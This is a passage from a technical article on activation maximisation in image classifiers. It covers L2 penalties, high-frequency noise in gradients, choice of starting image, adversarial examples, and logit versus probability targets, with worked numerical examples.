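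Nguyen and colleagues write that several researchers adopted L2 decay to avoid uninterpretable high-frequency images. The penalty isn't well suited to that purpose, and experiments by Yosinski and colleagues support this. After a random search over 300 combinations of settings, they chose four that gave recognisable pictures in different styles. Two used no L2 decay. A third, which they judged best, combined blurring with a decay of only 0.0001 per step, at which a pixel with zero gradient would take about 6,900 steps to lose half its value. The fourth used no blurring and a decay of 0.3, which would halve such a pixel's value in two steps, but its pictures of a gorilla still showed high-frequency patterns. This is not a controlled test of L2, because the combinations also differed in a constraint that sets small pixel values to zero, but it shows that even heavy decay can leave high frequencies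 in place.

### Why gradients contain so much high-frequency noise

The finished image has the same frequency content as its gradient, but this doesn't explain why the gradient has so much energy at high frequencies. Researchers have proposed several explanations, some attributing it to the trained weights and others to the architecture.

#### Larger weights for rarer signals

Yosinski and colleagues suggest that the cause is how networks compensate for weak signals. The first layer of an ImageNet network contains edge filters of different frequencies. On ImageNet validation photographs, the five lowest-frequency edge filters had an average activation of 90, about 17 times the average of 5.4 for the five highest-frequency ones. These averages cover all positions in the photographs and four separately trained networks. The difference probably arises because photographs have less energy at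 high frequencies.

A second-layer unit that combines both kinds of filter may need much larger weights on the high-frequency ones. A low-frequency filter that averages 90, with a weight of 1, contributes about as much as a high-frequency filter that averages 5.4, with a weight of 17. Backpropagation multiplies by the same weights on the way back to the pixels, so the gradient through the high-frequency filter is 17 times as large. If the two filters are otherwise similar in size, the gradient has nearly 300 times as much energy at the high frequency.

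A simple linear classifier shows the same tendency. Suppose two equally common classes differ by 10 on average in a low-frequency wave and by 1 in a high-frequency wave. Within each class, the two waves vary independently and normally, with variances of 100 and 1. The ideal classifier weights each wave by its difference divided by its variance, which gives weights of 0.1 and 1. The class image under the L2 penalty is proportional to these weights, so its high-frequency part is ten times as strong as its low-frequency part, even though the classes differ ten times as much at the low frequency. A penalty that divided each squared wave by twice its variance would instead give an image of (10, 1), which is the average difference between the classes.

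Yosinski and colleagues call their hypothesis tentative. It assumes that a filter's average activation represents its whole distribution of activations, which they had found true of most units. They do not report the second-layer weights, so the step from weak activations to large weights is an inference.

#### Strided convolution and pooling

Olah and colleagues emphasise the architecture more. They write that they do not fully understand the high-frequency patterns, but that strided convolutions and pooling seem to be an important part of the cause. A strided convolution moves its filter more than one pixel at a time, which shrinks the image, and each such step leaves a checkerboard pattern in the gradient.

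*Smooth Deep Saliency* (2024) gives the example of a 2 by 2 filter with weights 1, 1, 1 and −1 that moves across a 16 by 16 image with a stride of 2. Its positions never overlap, so each pixel is multiplied by only one of the four weights. The gradient of the summed output is therefore −1 at the same pixel in every 2 by 2 block and 1 at the other three. *Model Stitching and Visualization How GAN Generators can Invert Networks in Real-Time* (2023) describes a more extreme case, a 1 by 1 filter with a stride of 2, which occurs in the widely used ResNet34 and ResNet50. Such a filter skips three quarters of its input positions, so those positions receive no gradient from it.

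Max-pooling has a similar effect, because its gradient reaches only one position in each neighbourhood. Average-pooling over four values would give a smoother gradient, because each value would receive a quarter of it.

Muzellec, Fel and colleagues (2023), in *Saliency Strikes Back*, tested this account by measuring the frequencies in the gradient as it passed back through each layer of a ResNet50. High-frequency power jumped at each downsampling step and stayed fairly stable between steps. Replacing max-pooling and strided convolutions with average-pooling reduced the high-frequency power but did not eliminate it. They obtained similar results with VGG16, another convolutional network. In VGG16, max-pooling added less high-frequency power with a stride of 1 than with a stride of 2, but raising the stride from 2 to 4 made little difference.

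Muzellec and colleagues also found much the same profile in an untrained ResNet50, whose random weights have not adapted to the weak activations of high-frequency filters. The gradient can therefore be noisy without the compensation that Yosinski and colleagues propose, though that compensation could still add to the noise in a trained network.

The measurements come from gradients computed at photographs for saliency maps, not at class images. They are relevant because, by the stationary-point equation, a class image has the same frequencies as its own gradient, but that gradient could differ from the gradient at a photograph. Muzellec and colleagues also found that removing the high frequencies from the gradient hardly reduced its accuracy in predicting how the output would change, and they conclude that this content is mostly uninformative. It still affects activation maximisation, because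 a small step η along the gradient raises the logit by about η times the gradient's total energy, which includes the energy at high frequencies.

#### The effect of training

Experiments with adversarially trained networks show that architecture can't be the whole explanation. In adversarial training, a network learns to classify images correctly even after an optimiser has altered them slightly to make it fail. In *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations*, Engstrom, Tsipras and colleagues (2019) trained ResNet-50 networks with and without this method, keeping the same strides and pooling steps. They maximised units in the layer before the logits, with no penalty on the image. The standard network produced images that looked meaningless or contained abstract patterns, while the adversarially trained one produced easily recognisable features.

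*Feature Purification* (2020) reports a similar contrast in deep layers of a ResNet-34. It attributes the meaningless images to "dense mixtures" that build up in the weights during ordinary training and that adversarial training removes. *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with MAgnitude Constrained Optimization* (2023) also links high-frequency patterns to a lack of adversarial robustness.

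The linear logit may explain why robustness helps. The most harmful change to the image with a norm of at most ε lowers the logit by ε‖w‖. Adversarial training therefore discourages large weights unless they improve the classification enough to make up for this drop. In the example with two waves, it mainly discourages the high-frequency weight of 1, whose square is a hundred times that of the low-frequency weight, even though both waves separate the classes equally well (by one standard deviation each).

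#### Small filters

Ortega Caro, Ju and colleagues (2020), in *Local Convolutions Cause an Implicit Bias towards High Frequency Adversarial Examples*, propose an explanation that combines architecture and training. They argue that small filters lead a network to learn high-frequency features because a filter that covers only a few pixels cannot be confined to a narrow band of frequencies. They trained convolutional networks on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, with filters ranging from 3 by 3 pixels to the full 32 by 32. Smaller filters had a larger share of their energy at high frequencies, and the effect was stronger in deeper networks.

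In another test, the photographs contained an added hidden signal that revealed the class. With a high-frequency signal, a three-layer linear network with small filters reached 98.5% accuracy, compared with about 41% for one with full-width filters and for a fully connected network. All three reached 100% with a low-frequency signal. These results apply directly to the class images of linear networks, because a linear network's input gradient is its overall weight vector w and its class image under the L2 penalty is w/(2λ). A linear network that learns high-frequency weights therefore has a high-frequency class image.

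The effect also depended on the data. It appeared on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 but not on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. According to Ortega Caro and colleagues, MNIST has no useful high-frequency information. Some of what looks like noise in a class image may therefore be a pattern that helps the network classify photographs. Zhu and Cangelosi cite earlier work in which networks generalised well using high-frequency features that people might not recognise. The L2 penalty treats such features the same way as the checkerboards that strides and pooling leave in the gradient.

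## The mean image as starting point and centre of the penalty

Simonyan and colleagues use the mean image in three ways: the search starts from it (at x = 0), the L2 penalty pulls the image back towards it, and adding it to the finished x gives a picture that people can view. Each of these choices can be changed without changing the others.

In ordinary pixel values, with v for the image and m for the mean image, the objective is

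S_c − λ‖v − m‖².

A programmer can easily write λ‖v‖² instead, for example when the network subtracts the mean internally and the program works with the raw values v, where zero means black. Suppose a pixel has a mean of 120, each extra brightness level raises the logit by 0.02, and λ is 0.001. Under the correct penalty, the best value is 120 + 0.02/(2 × 0.001) = 130, a little brighter than average. Under a penalty on raw values, it is 0.02/(2 × 0.001) = 10, which is almost black even though brightening the pixel raises the logit. A pixel with no influence on the logit would end at 120 with the correct penalty and at 0 with the raw one.

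Starting at the mean image does not fix this. At the starting value of 120, the raw penalty pulls the pixel towards black with a strength of 2 × 0.001 × 120 = 0.24, twelve times the logit's gradient of 0.02, so the pixel darkens from the first update. For any linear logit with weights w, the best image is m + w/(2λ) under the correct penalty and w/(2λ) under the raw one, so using the raw penalty subtracts the whole mean image m from the result.

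*SALVE* applies its L2 penalty to the image x itself and pads x with the value 0.5 before each random shift. If x holds pixel values between 0 and 1, as the padding suggests, then 0.5 is mid-grey and the penalty pulls the image towards black.

Adding the mean image for display does not affect the search. *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled* omits the mean from its pictures for clarity, so their backgrounds are not directly comparable with those of the 2013 pictures.

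### A mean image or a mean colour

The mean can be a full image, as in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013), or a single colour. A full mean image has 150,528 values for colour images of 224 by 224 pixels. The VGG networks of *Very Deep Convolutional Networks for Large-Scale Image Recognition* (2014) subtract the training set's average red, green and blue values from every pixel, so x = 0 is an image of one uniform colour.

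A mean image, unlike a mean colour, only fits images of its own size. The method in *Spatial Pyramid Pooling in Deep Convolutional Networks for Visual Recognition* (2014) accepts images of different sizes, so on ImageNet it warps a 224 by 224 mean image to each new size. On two other datasets it subtracts 128 from every pixel instead.

Replacing the mean image with a mean colour makes little difference to classification. In a test for *DenseNet* (2014), it lowered the top-1 accuracy of AlexNet (the ImageNet network of Krizhevsky and colleagues) by only 0.2%. In activation maximisation, the replacement moves both the starting point and the centre of the penalty. If a pixel's own mean is 120 and the average for its colour channel is 115, the penalty pulls that pixel towards 115 instead of 120. The accuracy test doesn't show whether the two versions would lead to the same class image.

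### What the start can change

If the logit is a concave function of the image, the penalised objective has a single peak, and a search with small enough steps reaches it from any starting image. With a linear logit, each update multiplies the difference between the images of two searches by the fade factor, 1 − 2ηλ, so the difference eventually disappears. With λ = 0.001 and η = 1, about 67% of it remains after 200 updates, so the class image from an unfinished search can still contain much of the starting image.

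The logit of a deep network generally isn't concave, so different starts can lead to different local optima. A logit for one pixel shows how:

S = 2·max(0, x) + 2·max(0, −x).

This logit rises when the pixel becomes brighter or darker than the mean. With λ = 0.5, the objective has two equal peaks, at x = 2 and x = −2. A search that starts slightly above the mean ends at the bright peak, and one that starts slightly below ends at the dark peak.

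Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune found something similar in a real network in *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*. They started from the ImageNet mean plus Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of one brightness level (1/255 on a scale from 0 to 1). Different draws of this noise led to different pictures of the same class, which they describe as different local optima. They show the pictures side by side but don't measure the differences.

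Other accounts differ on how much the starting image matters. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* states that the results depend heavily on it. In their 2019 survey, Nguyen and colleagues write that different random starts often converge to similar images, as Erhan and colleagues had found for hidden units. Both statements may be true, since two images can show the same kind of object with the details in different places.

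Results can also vary when the starting image is fixed. *Human-aligned Deep Learning* (2025) reports six searches that began from the same noise image, with the same settings and a fixed random seed, and still produced somewhat different pictures. It attributes the variation to the iterative gradient procedure itself and treats it as a useful way to explore what a unit has learned. A possible cause is that parallel hardware can add numbers in a different order on each run, which changes the rounding. An experimenter measuring the effect of the starting noise should therefore also repeat the search from a single start.

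### Whether the search needs noise

Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune added noise "to break symmetry". Simonyan and colleagues do not mention noise, though their paper omits many other details.

In the one-pixel example, noise is necessary. At x = 0, both rectified units have an input of exactly zero, so neither passes any gradient back and the search never leaves the mean image. The same happens in any ReLU network without biases, because every weighted sum is zero when x = 0.

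Biases normally prevent this. At the mean image, each filter in the first layer outputs its own bias, rectified, at every position, and only filters with positive biases contribute to the first update. The 2013 network also has fully connected layers, which give each position its own weights, so the gradient generally differs across the image. The search can therefore start without noise and produce an uneven picture. AlexNet, which Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune used, also has fully connected layers, so they probably didn't need noise to start the search. The noise was more useful for producing several pictures per class.

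Noise may matter more in networks such as ResNets, which average each filter's output over all positions before the last layer. If every pixel has the same value, the gradient of such a network repeats at regular intervals across the image, except where the borders affect it. Without noise, the updates would tend to preserve this repetition.

Noise also removes ties in max-pooling. At the mean image, the values in a pooling neighbourhood are often equal, so the gradient's path depends on the software's tie-breaking rule.

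### Starting from the average of similar photographs

Averages of real photographs offer a more deliberate way to vary the starting image. In *Multifaceted Feature Visualization*, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2016) suspected that a class image often mixes fragments because nothing in the search specifies which version of the object to produce. Bell peppers, for example, can be red or green, whole or cut open. Nguyen et al. therefore started each search from the average of photographs showing one version, which they call a facet.

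They used a variant of AlexNet and about 1,300 training photographs per class. The procedure has six steps:

1. Run each photograph through the network and record the 4,096 values in the last layer before the logits.
2. Reduce these to 50 values with principal component analysis, which keeps the directions in which the photographs vary most.
3. Arrange the photographs on a plane with t-SNE, a method that places similar items close together.
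4. Divide the plane into ten clusters with k-means, which groups points around ten centres.
5. Average the 15 photographs nearest to each centre.
6. Run activation maximisation from each average.

Averages of 15 photographs worked better than single photographs or averages of 50, 100 or 200. Nguyen and colleagues used total variation and small random shifts of the image instead of an L2 penalty.

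The ten searches for "bell pepper" produced, among others, a single red pepper on white, several red peppers, yellow peppers, and green peppers on the plant. For "movie theater", some pictures showed rows of seats and others showed the building from outside. For "grocery store", they included rows of produce, a cashier and a shop front. The network ranked "grocery store" second for some of these pictures, after "custard apple" or "fig". Similarly, some training photographs of grocery stores mainly show fruit.

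The method always gives ten pictures because the experimenter sets the number of clusters, so the number of pictures does not measure how many versions a network distinguishes. Different starts can also lead to similar pictures. For some hidden units, searches that started from averages as different as a white photocopier and a truck both ended with a yellow dog.

#### How much of the start survives

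Nguyen and colleagues tested how the starting image affects the result by blending pairs of photographs from different clusters in varying proportions and starting a search from each blend. The results usually resembled one of the two types rather than a mixture. A search could begin with ostriches on a grassy plain and end with a similar scene containing a different number of ostriches. Some results did not reflect the starting image at all. For example, searches that began with photographs of cut or stuffed peppers produced whole ones. The possible reasons they give include that whole peppers are more common in the training set and that the network never associated stuffing with the class.

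They offer two explanations for why averages help. An average may provide a general colour layout, or it may contain faint copies of the original photographs, one or more of which the search recovers. They consider the evidence inconclusive. In either case, the starting image contains information about the class that did not come from the network. The ImageNet mean contains much less of this information because it averages photographs from all 1,000 classes. If an ostrich picture has a blue sky, the sky may come partly from the 15 photographs rather than entirely from the network's gradient.

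If the L2 penalty is centred on the ordinary mean image, a facet's average could gradually fade from the picture that started from it. For a linear logit, all ten starts would lead to the same picture. Centring the penalty on each facet's average would preserve the differences between the pictures, but they would then contain the averages regardless of what the network had learned. Nguyen and colleagues tried a related L2 penalty for hidden units, which kept the network's internal code for the image near the code for the starting average. Their preliminary experiments showed no improvement.

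### A photograph in place of the mean image

If the search starts from a photograph p instead of the mean image, and the penalty is also centred on p, the objective becomes S_c − λ‖v − p‖². For a linear logit, the best image is p + w/(2λ), so the search adds the same pattern to the photograph as it would to the mean image.

This pattern can change the label even when it is too faint to see. Suppose a linear logit has 150,528 weights, each 0.001 or −0.001. With λ = 0.0005, the best image differs from the mean image by one brightness level in every pixel value, and its logit is about 150 higher. It would still look almost blank. If the same change were made to a photograph of a school bus, the photograph would look the same, but the network might label it an ostrich. A photograph altered in this way is called an adversarial example.

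Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues produced such examples for AlexNet in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013). They minimised a penalty on the change to the photograph plus a loss that is low when the network favours the new label, while keeping the pixel values between 0 and 1. They varied the penalty's weight, c, to find approximately the smallest change that produced the new label. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) writes the penalty as c times the squared L2 distance from the photograph, the same form as the penalty for class images. The main differences are that Szegedy and colleagues used a loss instead of the logit and looked for the smallest sufficient change instead of fixing λ.

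Szegedy and colleagues show photographs of various things that AlexNet labelled correctly before the change and as "ostrich" afterwards. The average distortion over 64 examples was 0.0065, or about 1.7 brightness levels. This is less than twice the standard deviation of the noise that Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune added to their starting image, so the direction of a change matters far more than its size. Szegedy and colleagues also found that a classifier still labelled 51% of handwritten digits correctly after random noise with a standard deviation of 1 had made them hard for people to read. Optimised changes of about 0.06 reduced the accuracy to zero.

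*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014) points out that linear classifiers have the same weakness, as the formula p + w/(2λ) would suggest. Smaller weights should make such a classifier harder to fool. Consistent with this, when Szegedy and colleagues penalised large weights much more heavily in training, the distortion needed to reduce a linear digit classifier's accuracy to zero rose from 0.062 to 0.14. Its error on ordinary test digits also rose, from 7.4% to 20%.

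*Probing the Probes* (2025) starts from random images rather than a photograph and adjusts them to maximise how closely a network's internal activations match a chosen concept, such as "boat". Without further constraints, the resulting images often contain high-frequency patterns like those in adversarial examples.

Conversely, starting from a photograph does not always produce an adversarial example. In their tests with blended photographs, Nguyen and colleagues also started some searches from single photographs. Total variation and random shifts constrained these searches, but no penalty kept the image close to the photograph, and the searches visibly redrew the ostriches. Adversarial changes are therefore invisible largely because a strong penalty is centred on the photograph.

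With an adversarially trained classifier, the search adds meaningful features of the new class to the photograph instead of imperceptible changes, according to *Enhancing Diffusion-Based Image Synthesis with Robust Classifier Guidance* (2022). *Image Synthesis with a Single (Robust) Classifier* (2019) uses an adversarially trained network to generate pictures. Its optimisation is deterministic, so it gets variety by starting from random images drawn from a normal distribution fitted to the photographs of the target class.

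## Logit, probability and log-probability as targets

The searches described so far raise different quantities. Simonyan and colleagues raised the logit S_c, while *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled* raised the softmax probability p_c. Nguyen, Clune and colleagues (2016) used the log-probability, log p_c, in *Plug & Play Generative Networks*. A fourth candidate is the exponential of the logit, exp(S_c). Lerma and Lucas (2023) point out in *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?* that Grad-CAM++, a method for drawing heatmaps over photographs, uses it.

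Without a penalty, p_c and log p_c reach their maximum at the same images, as do S_c and exp(S_c). With the L2 penalty, each of the four targets can produce a different class image.

### The four gradients

The gradient of the log-probability follows from writing it as

log p_c = S_c − log Σ_k exp(S_k).

The derivative of log Σ_j exp(S_j) with respect to S_k is exp(S_k) / Σ_j exp(S_j), which is p_k. By the chain rule, the gradient of log Σ_j exp(S_j) is Σ_k p_k∇S_k, the average of the logits' gradients weighted by class probability. The gradient of p_c is p_c times the gradient of log p_c, because p_c = exp(log p_c).

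| Target | Gradient with respect to the image |
|---|---|
| S_c | ∇S_c |
| exp(S_c) | exp(S_c) ∇S_c |
| log p_c | ∇S_c − Σ_k p_k∇S_k |
| p_c | p_c (∇S_c − Σ_k p_k∇S_k) |

At any image, the gradient of p_c equals the gradient of log p_c multiplied by p_c, so the two point in the same direction. Both include the gradients of the other classes' logits.

The weighted average includes the target class itself. To separate the rivals, let r be the average of their gradients alone, with each rival weighted by its share of the remaining probability, p_k/(1 − p_c). In the earlier example with logits of 1.0 for cat, 2.2 for chicken and 0.3 for dog, the rivals of cat have weights of 0.87 (chicken) and 0.13 (dog). The two gradients become

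∇log p_c = (1 − p_c)(∇S_c − r)

∇p_c = p_c(1 − p_c)(∇S_c − r).

The 2025 paper *CAMs as Shapley Value-based Explainers* proves the same relation for Grad-CAM, which uses gradients to mark the regions of a photograph that raise a class's score. The heatmap for the probability is a weighted sum of the differences between the target class's logit heatmap and each rival class's. If the target's logit heatmap also highlights a region that belongs to a rival, the subtraction removes that region's influence.

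Lerma and Lucas compared heatmaps for the probability and the log-probability on VGG19, an ImageNet network. In the example they show, the two were almost identical with Grad-CAM. This follows from the formulas, because Grad-CAM uses the gradient at a single photograph, where p_c only rescales it. The heatmaps differed with RSI Grad-CAM, which combines gradients from a series of images leading up to the photograph. Since p_c changes along the series, it gives some images more weight than others. In activation maximisation, p_c also changes from one update to the next.

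The factor in front of ∇S_c − r depends on how confident the network already is:

| p_c | Factor for the probability, p_c(1 − p_c) | Factor for the log-probability, 1 − p_c |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.000999 | 0.999 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| 0.999 | 0.000999 | 0.001 |

If a network assigns roughly equal probability to each of its 1,000 classes at the mean image, the search starts near the top row, where the probability's gradient is about a thousand times smaller than the log-probability's. Near the bottom row, both gradients fade because the probability has almost no room left to rise. The logit's gradient isn't scaled down in this way, so the search can keep adding to the goose in the image even when the network already gives the label a probability of 99.9%.

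### A two-class example

Suppose a network classifies two-pixel images into two classes, with S_A = x₁ and S_B = 2x₂, and let λ = 0.5. Brightening x₁ raises S_A, and darkening x₂ lowers S_B. With this λ, the image at a stationary point equals the gradient of its target.

For the logit S_A, the gradient is (1, 0) everywhere, so the best image is (1, 0). For log p_A, the gradient is q(1, −2), where q = 1 − p_A. The best image is therefore (q, −2q), and its logits differ by q + 4q = 5q. Putting this difference into the softmax gives q = 1/(1 + exp(5q)), so q is about 0.24. The gradient of p_A itself has an extra factor of p_A, which makes the image slightly fainter.

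| Target | Best image | S_A | S_B | p_A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S_A | (1, 0) | 1 | 0 | 0.73 |
| log p_A | (0.24, −0.47) | 0.24 | −0.94 | 0.76 |
| p_A | (0.20, −0.40) | 0.20 | −0.79 | 0.73 |

The network is about equally confident in all three images, but only the logit's image produces that confidence by showing A. In the other two, x₂ accounts for 80% of the penalty, so more of the penalty comes from suppressing B than from showing A. Simonyan and colleagues chose the logit to avoid this, and Zhu and Cangelosi give the same reason for their choice.

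Suppression dominates here because S_B responds twice as strongly to its pixel as S_A does to its own. If S_B were 0.5x₂, the images for p_A and log p_A would be proportional to (1, −0.5) and would mostly show A. In a network with many classes, the result also depends on how the other classes' gradients combine. If these gradients point in different directions and none of the other classes has much of the probability, they largely cancel in the average r.

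### How the penalty affects each target

A linear logit has no best image without the penalty. The log-probability may not have one either, even though it cannot exceed 0. In the two-class example, p_A approaches 1 as x₁ grows and x₂ falls, but never reaches it. With λ = 0, the search would keep increasing x₁ and decreasing x₂ forever, more and more slowly.

The upper limits also make the same λ much stricter for some targets than for others. The best image must score at least as well as the mean image, so its penalty cannot exceed the gain in the target. For the probability, that gain is always less than 1. With λ = 0.001 on the 0 to 255 scale, the squared pixel values must sum to less than 1,000. A 224 by 224 colour image has 150,528 values, so the typical change is at most about 0.08 brightness levels, which is too small to see. For the log-probability, the gain is at most 6.9 if p_c starts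 at 0.001, which allows about 0.2 levels. The logit has no fixed limit, so its image can have far more contrast. Comparing the targets therefore requires tuning λ separately for each.

For p_c and log p_c, there is an exact way to convert λ. Suppose x* is the best image for the probability under λ and p* is its probability. Then x* is also a best image for the log-probability under the stronger penalty λ/p*. For the proof, let x be any other image. Since log t ≤ t − 1 for any positive t,

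log p_c(x) − log p* ≤ (p_c(x) − p*)/p*.

Because x* maximises the penalised probability, p_c(x) − p* is at most λ(‖x‖² − ‖x*‖²). The gain in log-probability is therefore at most (λ/p*)(‖x‖² − ‖x*‖²), which is the extra penalty on x when the weight is λ/p*. In the two-class example, the image (0.20, −0.40), which is best for the probability, is also best for the log-probability when λ = 0.5/0.73, or about 0.69.

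Any image that is optimal for the probability is therefore also optimal for the log-probability under some stronger penalty. The targets can still give different images in practice, because a search may stop at a local optimum or make almost no progress where the gradient is tiny.

The exponential of the logit has the opposite problem, because it can outgrow the penalty. For a single pixel with S = x and λ = 0.5, the gradient of the objective is exp(x) − x, which is positive for every x, so the search never stops. With λ = 2, the gradient is exp(x) − 4x, and a search from the mean image stops at about 0.36, but one that starts above about 2.15 never stops. Clipping the pixels would stop it, but the clipping limits would then determine the contrast instead of λ. Grad-CAM++ does not have this problem, because it leaves the photograph unchanged.

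### Similar classes

An image can have equally high logits for two classes. Nguyen, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2016), in *Synthesizing the preferred inputs for neurons in neural networks*, generated images for all 1,000 outputs of CaffeNet, a close variant of AlexNet, by maximising each logit. They limited the search to images that a second network, trained to generate realistic images, could produce. The images for many pairs of classes looked very similar, including baboon and macaque, and hartebeest and impala (both antelopes).

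To check whether their method was at fault, they compared four such pairs with the training photographs that most activated each output. The pictures closely reflected the photographs. In both, bullfrogs often had darker and rougher skin than tree frogs, impalas had longer horns and yellower coats than hartebeests, and Indian and African elephants were almost indistinguishable. When they maximised the softmax probability instead, they got distinct patterns for the two elephants, but they describe this result as preliminary and did not publish the pictures.

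The 2019 survey by Nguyen and colleagues treats the overlap as a weakness of the logit. Raising the hartebeest logit is likely to raise the impala logit as well, possibly to a higher value, so the picture may not show what is unique to hartebeests. They recommend maximising the probability or the log-probability to get a picture that activates its own class more than any other.

A small example shows what each target gains and loses. Let x₁ stand for an antelope's body and x₂ for a mark that only hartebeests have:

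S_hartebeest = 3x₁ + x₂

S_impala = 4x₁ − x₂.

With λ = 0.5, the best image for the hartebeest logit is (3, 1). Its hartebeest logit is 10, but its impala logit is 11, so the network labels it "impala". The best image for the hartebeest's log-probability is about (−0.24, 0.47). The network labels this image correctly, but the image shows how a hartebeest differs from an impala rather than what a hartebeest looks like, and it has less of an antelope's body than the mean image has.

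The log-probability works better as a target if the network also has a quite different class. If we add a lemon class whose logit is always 0, the best image becomes about (0.25, 0.62). Showing the body now raises the log-probability, because it makes "lemon" less likely. In a network with 1,000 classes, maximising the log-probability can therefore produce features that similar classes share, as long as those features make the other classes less likely.

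### Adding the same function to every logit

Another argument against the logit is that the training loss usually doesn't determine its absolute value. Classifiers usually learn by minimising the cross-entropy loss, which is minus the log-probability of the correct class. The logits (10, 9, 9) and (1, 0, 0) give the same probabilities, about 0.58, 0.21 and 0.21, so they also give the same loss.

Adding the same function of the image, g(x), to every logit S_k leaves all the probabilities and the loss unchanged, but it changes the gradient of each logit S_c from ∇S_c to ∇S_c + ∇g. The log-probability's gradient stays the same because ∇g appears in both ∇S_c and the weighted average subtracted from it, and cancels. Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, conclude that individual logits and their gradients are meaningless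 on their own.

In the two-class example, adding 3x₂ to both logits moves the logit's class image from (1, 0) to (1, 3) but does not change the probability and log-probability images. More generally, if the logits are linear, adding g(x) = a·x to all of them, where a is a faint picture of a teapot, would put the teapot in every logit's class image without changing how the network classifies any photograph.

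The 2023 paper *A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores* demonstrates the effect on heatmaps by altering a network so that all the logits depend strongly on the units in one corner of the last pooling layer. Heatmaps based on logits can then change radically, while those based on probabilities stay the same.

The sign of a logit is arbitrary for the same reason, as *Beyond Softmax* (2025) notes for another kind of heatmap. The logits (−4, −5, −5) give the same probabilities as (10, 9, 9), so a positive logit alone is not evidence for a class. This also complicates comparisons between networks, such as those of Ukaye and colleagues, because two networks that classify every image identically could reach different final logits.

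#### Why logit gradients still look meaningful

If training leaves ∇g free, it is puzzling that the gradients of logits usually have a clear structure. Srinivas and Fleuret suggest an explanation based on probability densities. They treat exp(S_c), divided by a constant, as the joint density of the image and the class. Adding this up over the classes gives the density that the network implicitly assigns to the image itself, which is proportional to Σ_k exp(S_k). The logit then splits into two parts:

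S_c = log p_c + log Σ_k exp(S_k).

Maximising the logit therefore rewards an image both for belonging to the class and for having a high implicit density. Cross-entropy training directly constrains only log p_c, but Srinivas and Fleuret hypothesise that the implicit density still comes to resemble that of real photographs.

They tested this with an 18-layer ResNet on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. An extra term in the training loss pulled the implicit density towards that of the photographs. This made the gradients more structured and better at explaining the network's output, and weakening the match had the opposite effect. The extra term also lowered accuracy from 78.0% to 72.2%. The experiment shows that changing the match changes the gradients, but they only conjecture that ordinary training produces such a match.

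On this reading, Simonyan and colleagues' method finds peaks of the implicit density, so Srinivas and Fleuret think we may learn little from it about how the network distinguishes classes. *Plug & Play Generative Networks* takes the density of images from a separate prior, such as the Gaussian that corresponds to the L2 penalty, so it uses the classifier only for log p_c.

#### What weight decay does to the shared part

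The loss does not determine the shared function g, but other parts of training can. The last layer computes each logit as a weighted sum of the values in the layer below, plus a constant. If each value's weights across all the classes sum to zero, the average logit is the same for every image, so no shared function can affect the gradients.

Kunin, Sagastuy-Brena and colleagues (2020), in *Neural Mechanics*, show that the gradient of the loss never changes these sums, because the loss does not depend on them. The sums therefore keep their random initial values unless training includes weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each update and so shrinks the sums exponentially towards zero. Kunin and colleagues trained VGG-16 on Tiny ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, and the measured sums followed the predicted curves almost perfectly.

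With a step size of 0.1, a weight decay of 0.005 halves the sums in about 1,400 updates, while a weight decay of 0.0001 takes about 69,000. Even without weight decay, the shared part may be small. If the starting weights for 1,000 classes are drawn independently from a distribution with mean zero, their average is typically about a thirtieth the size of a single weight. An ordinary network is therefore unlikely to have a large shared function like the teapot, although the loss alone would allow it.

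### Differences between logits

A target made from differences between logits removes any shared function, whatever the training did. The simplest choice subtracts the average logit over all C classes:

S_c − (1/C) Σ_k S_k.

Subtracting the mean logit turns both (10, 9, 9) and (1, 0, 0) into about (0.67, −0.33, −0.33). The gradient of a class's mean-subtracted logit equals the gradient of its log-probability at an image where all the classes are equally probable, but it has no factor that shrinks as the network becomes confident. Like the plain logit, this target can grow without limit, so it needs the penalty. In the two-class example, its best image is (0.5, −1).

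With many classes, the logit minus the average of the other classes' logits usually behaves much like the plain logit. *Reproducibility review of "Why Not Other Classes"* (2025) compared Grad-CAM heatmaps for the two targets, using a VGG-16 network on CUB-200, a set of bird photographs. The heatmaps were almost the same because each of the other classes had such a small weight. If weight decay has made the last layer's weights sum to zero across classes, the average logit is constant and subtracting it doesn't change the class image. Subtracting the average therefore removes any function added equally to every logit, but does little to separate similar classes such as hartebeest and impala.

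For selectivity, one can subtract the strongest rival's logit instead:

S_c − max_{k≠c} S_k.

This difference is positive exactly when the network ranks class c first. In the two-class example, the best image for A is (1, −2), and the best image for B is its negative, (−1, 2). The review likewise found that the heatmaps of the two most probable classes were inverses of each other. With only two classes, such an image shows how they differ but not what they have in common.

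With more classes, the strongest rival can change during the search, and the gradient then changes abruptly. In the example with hartebeest, impala and lemon, the search moves towards more body while lemon is the strongest rival and towards less body while impala is. The best image is about (0.41, 1.65), where the two rivals tie. Gradient ascent with a fixed step size would keep crossing the boundary where they tie instead of settling at that point.

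The experimenter can also choose the rival class in advance. Nguyen and colleagues suggest in their survey that maximising the impala output while minimising the hartebeest output could show how a network tells the two apart. *Constraint Learning by Optimizing over Trained Neural Networks* (2026) uses this kind of target to look for adversarial examples near a given photograph. It maximises the logit of one wrong class minus the logit of the correct class, and a positive difference means that the network gives the wrong class a higher score. It can omit the softmax because the softmax preserves the order of the logits.

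The log-probability is a smoother alternative to subtracting the strongest rival's logit. It weights every rival class by its probability, so its gradient shifts gradually as one rival overtakes another. In the review's heatmaps, this weighting gave results similar to subtracting only the strongest rival, but with more detail when several classes were plausible. However, the log-probability's gradient contains the factor 1 − p_c, which weakens it as p_c approaches 1, whereas the gradient of the difference from the strongest rival has no such factor.

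## Why maximising the softmax probability gives poorer images

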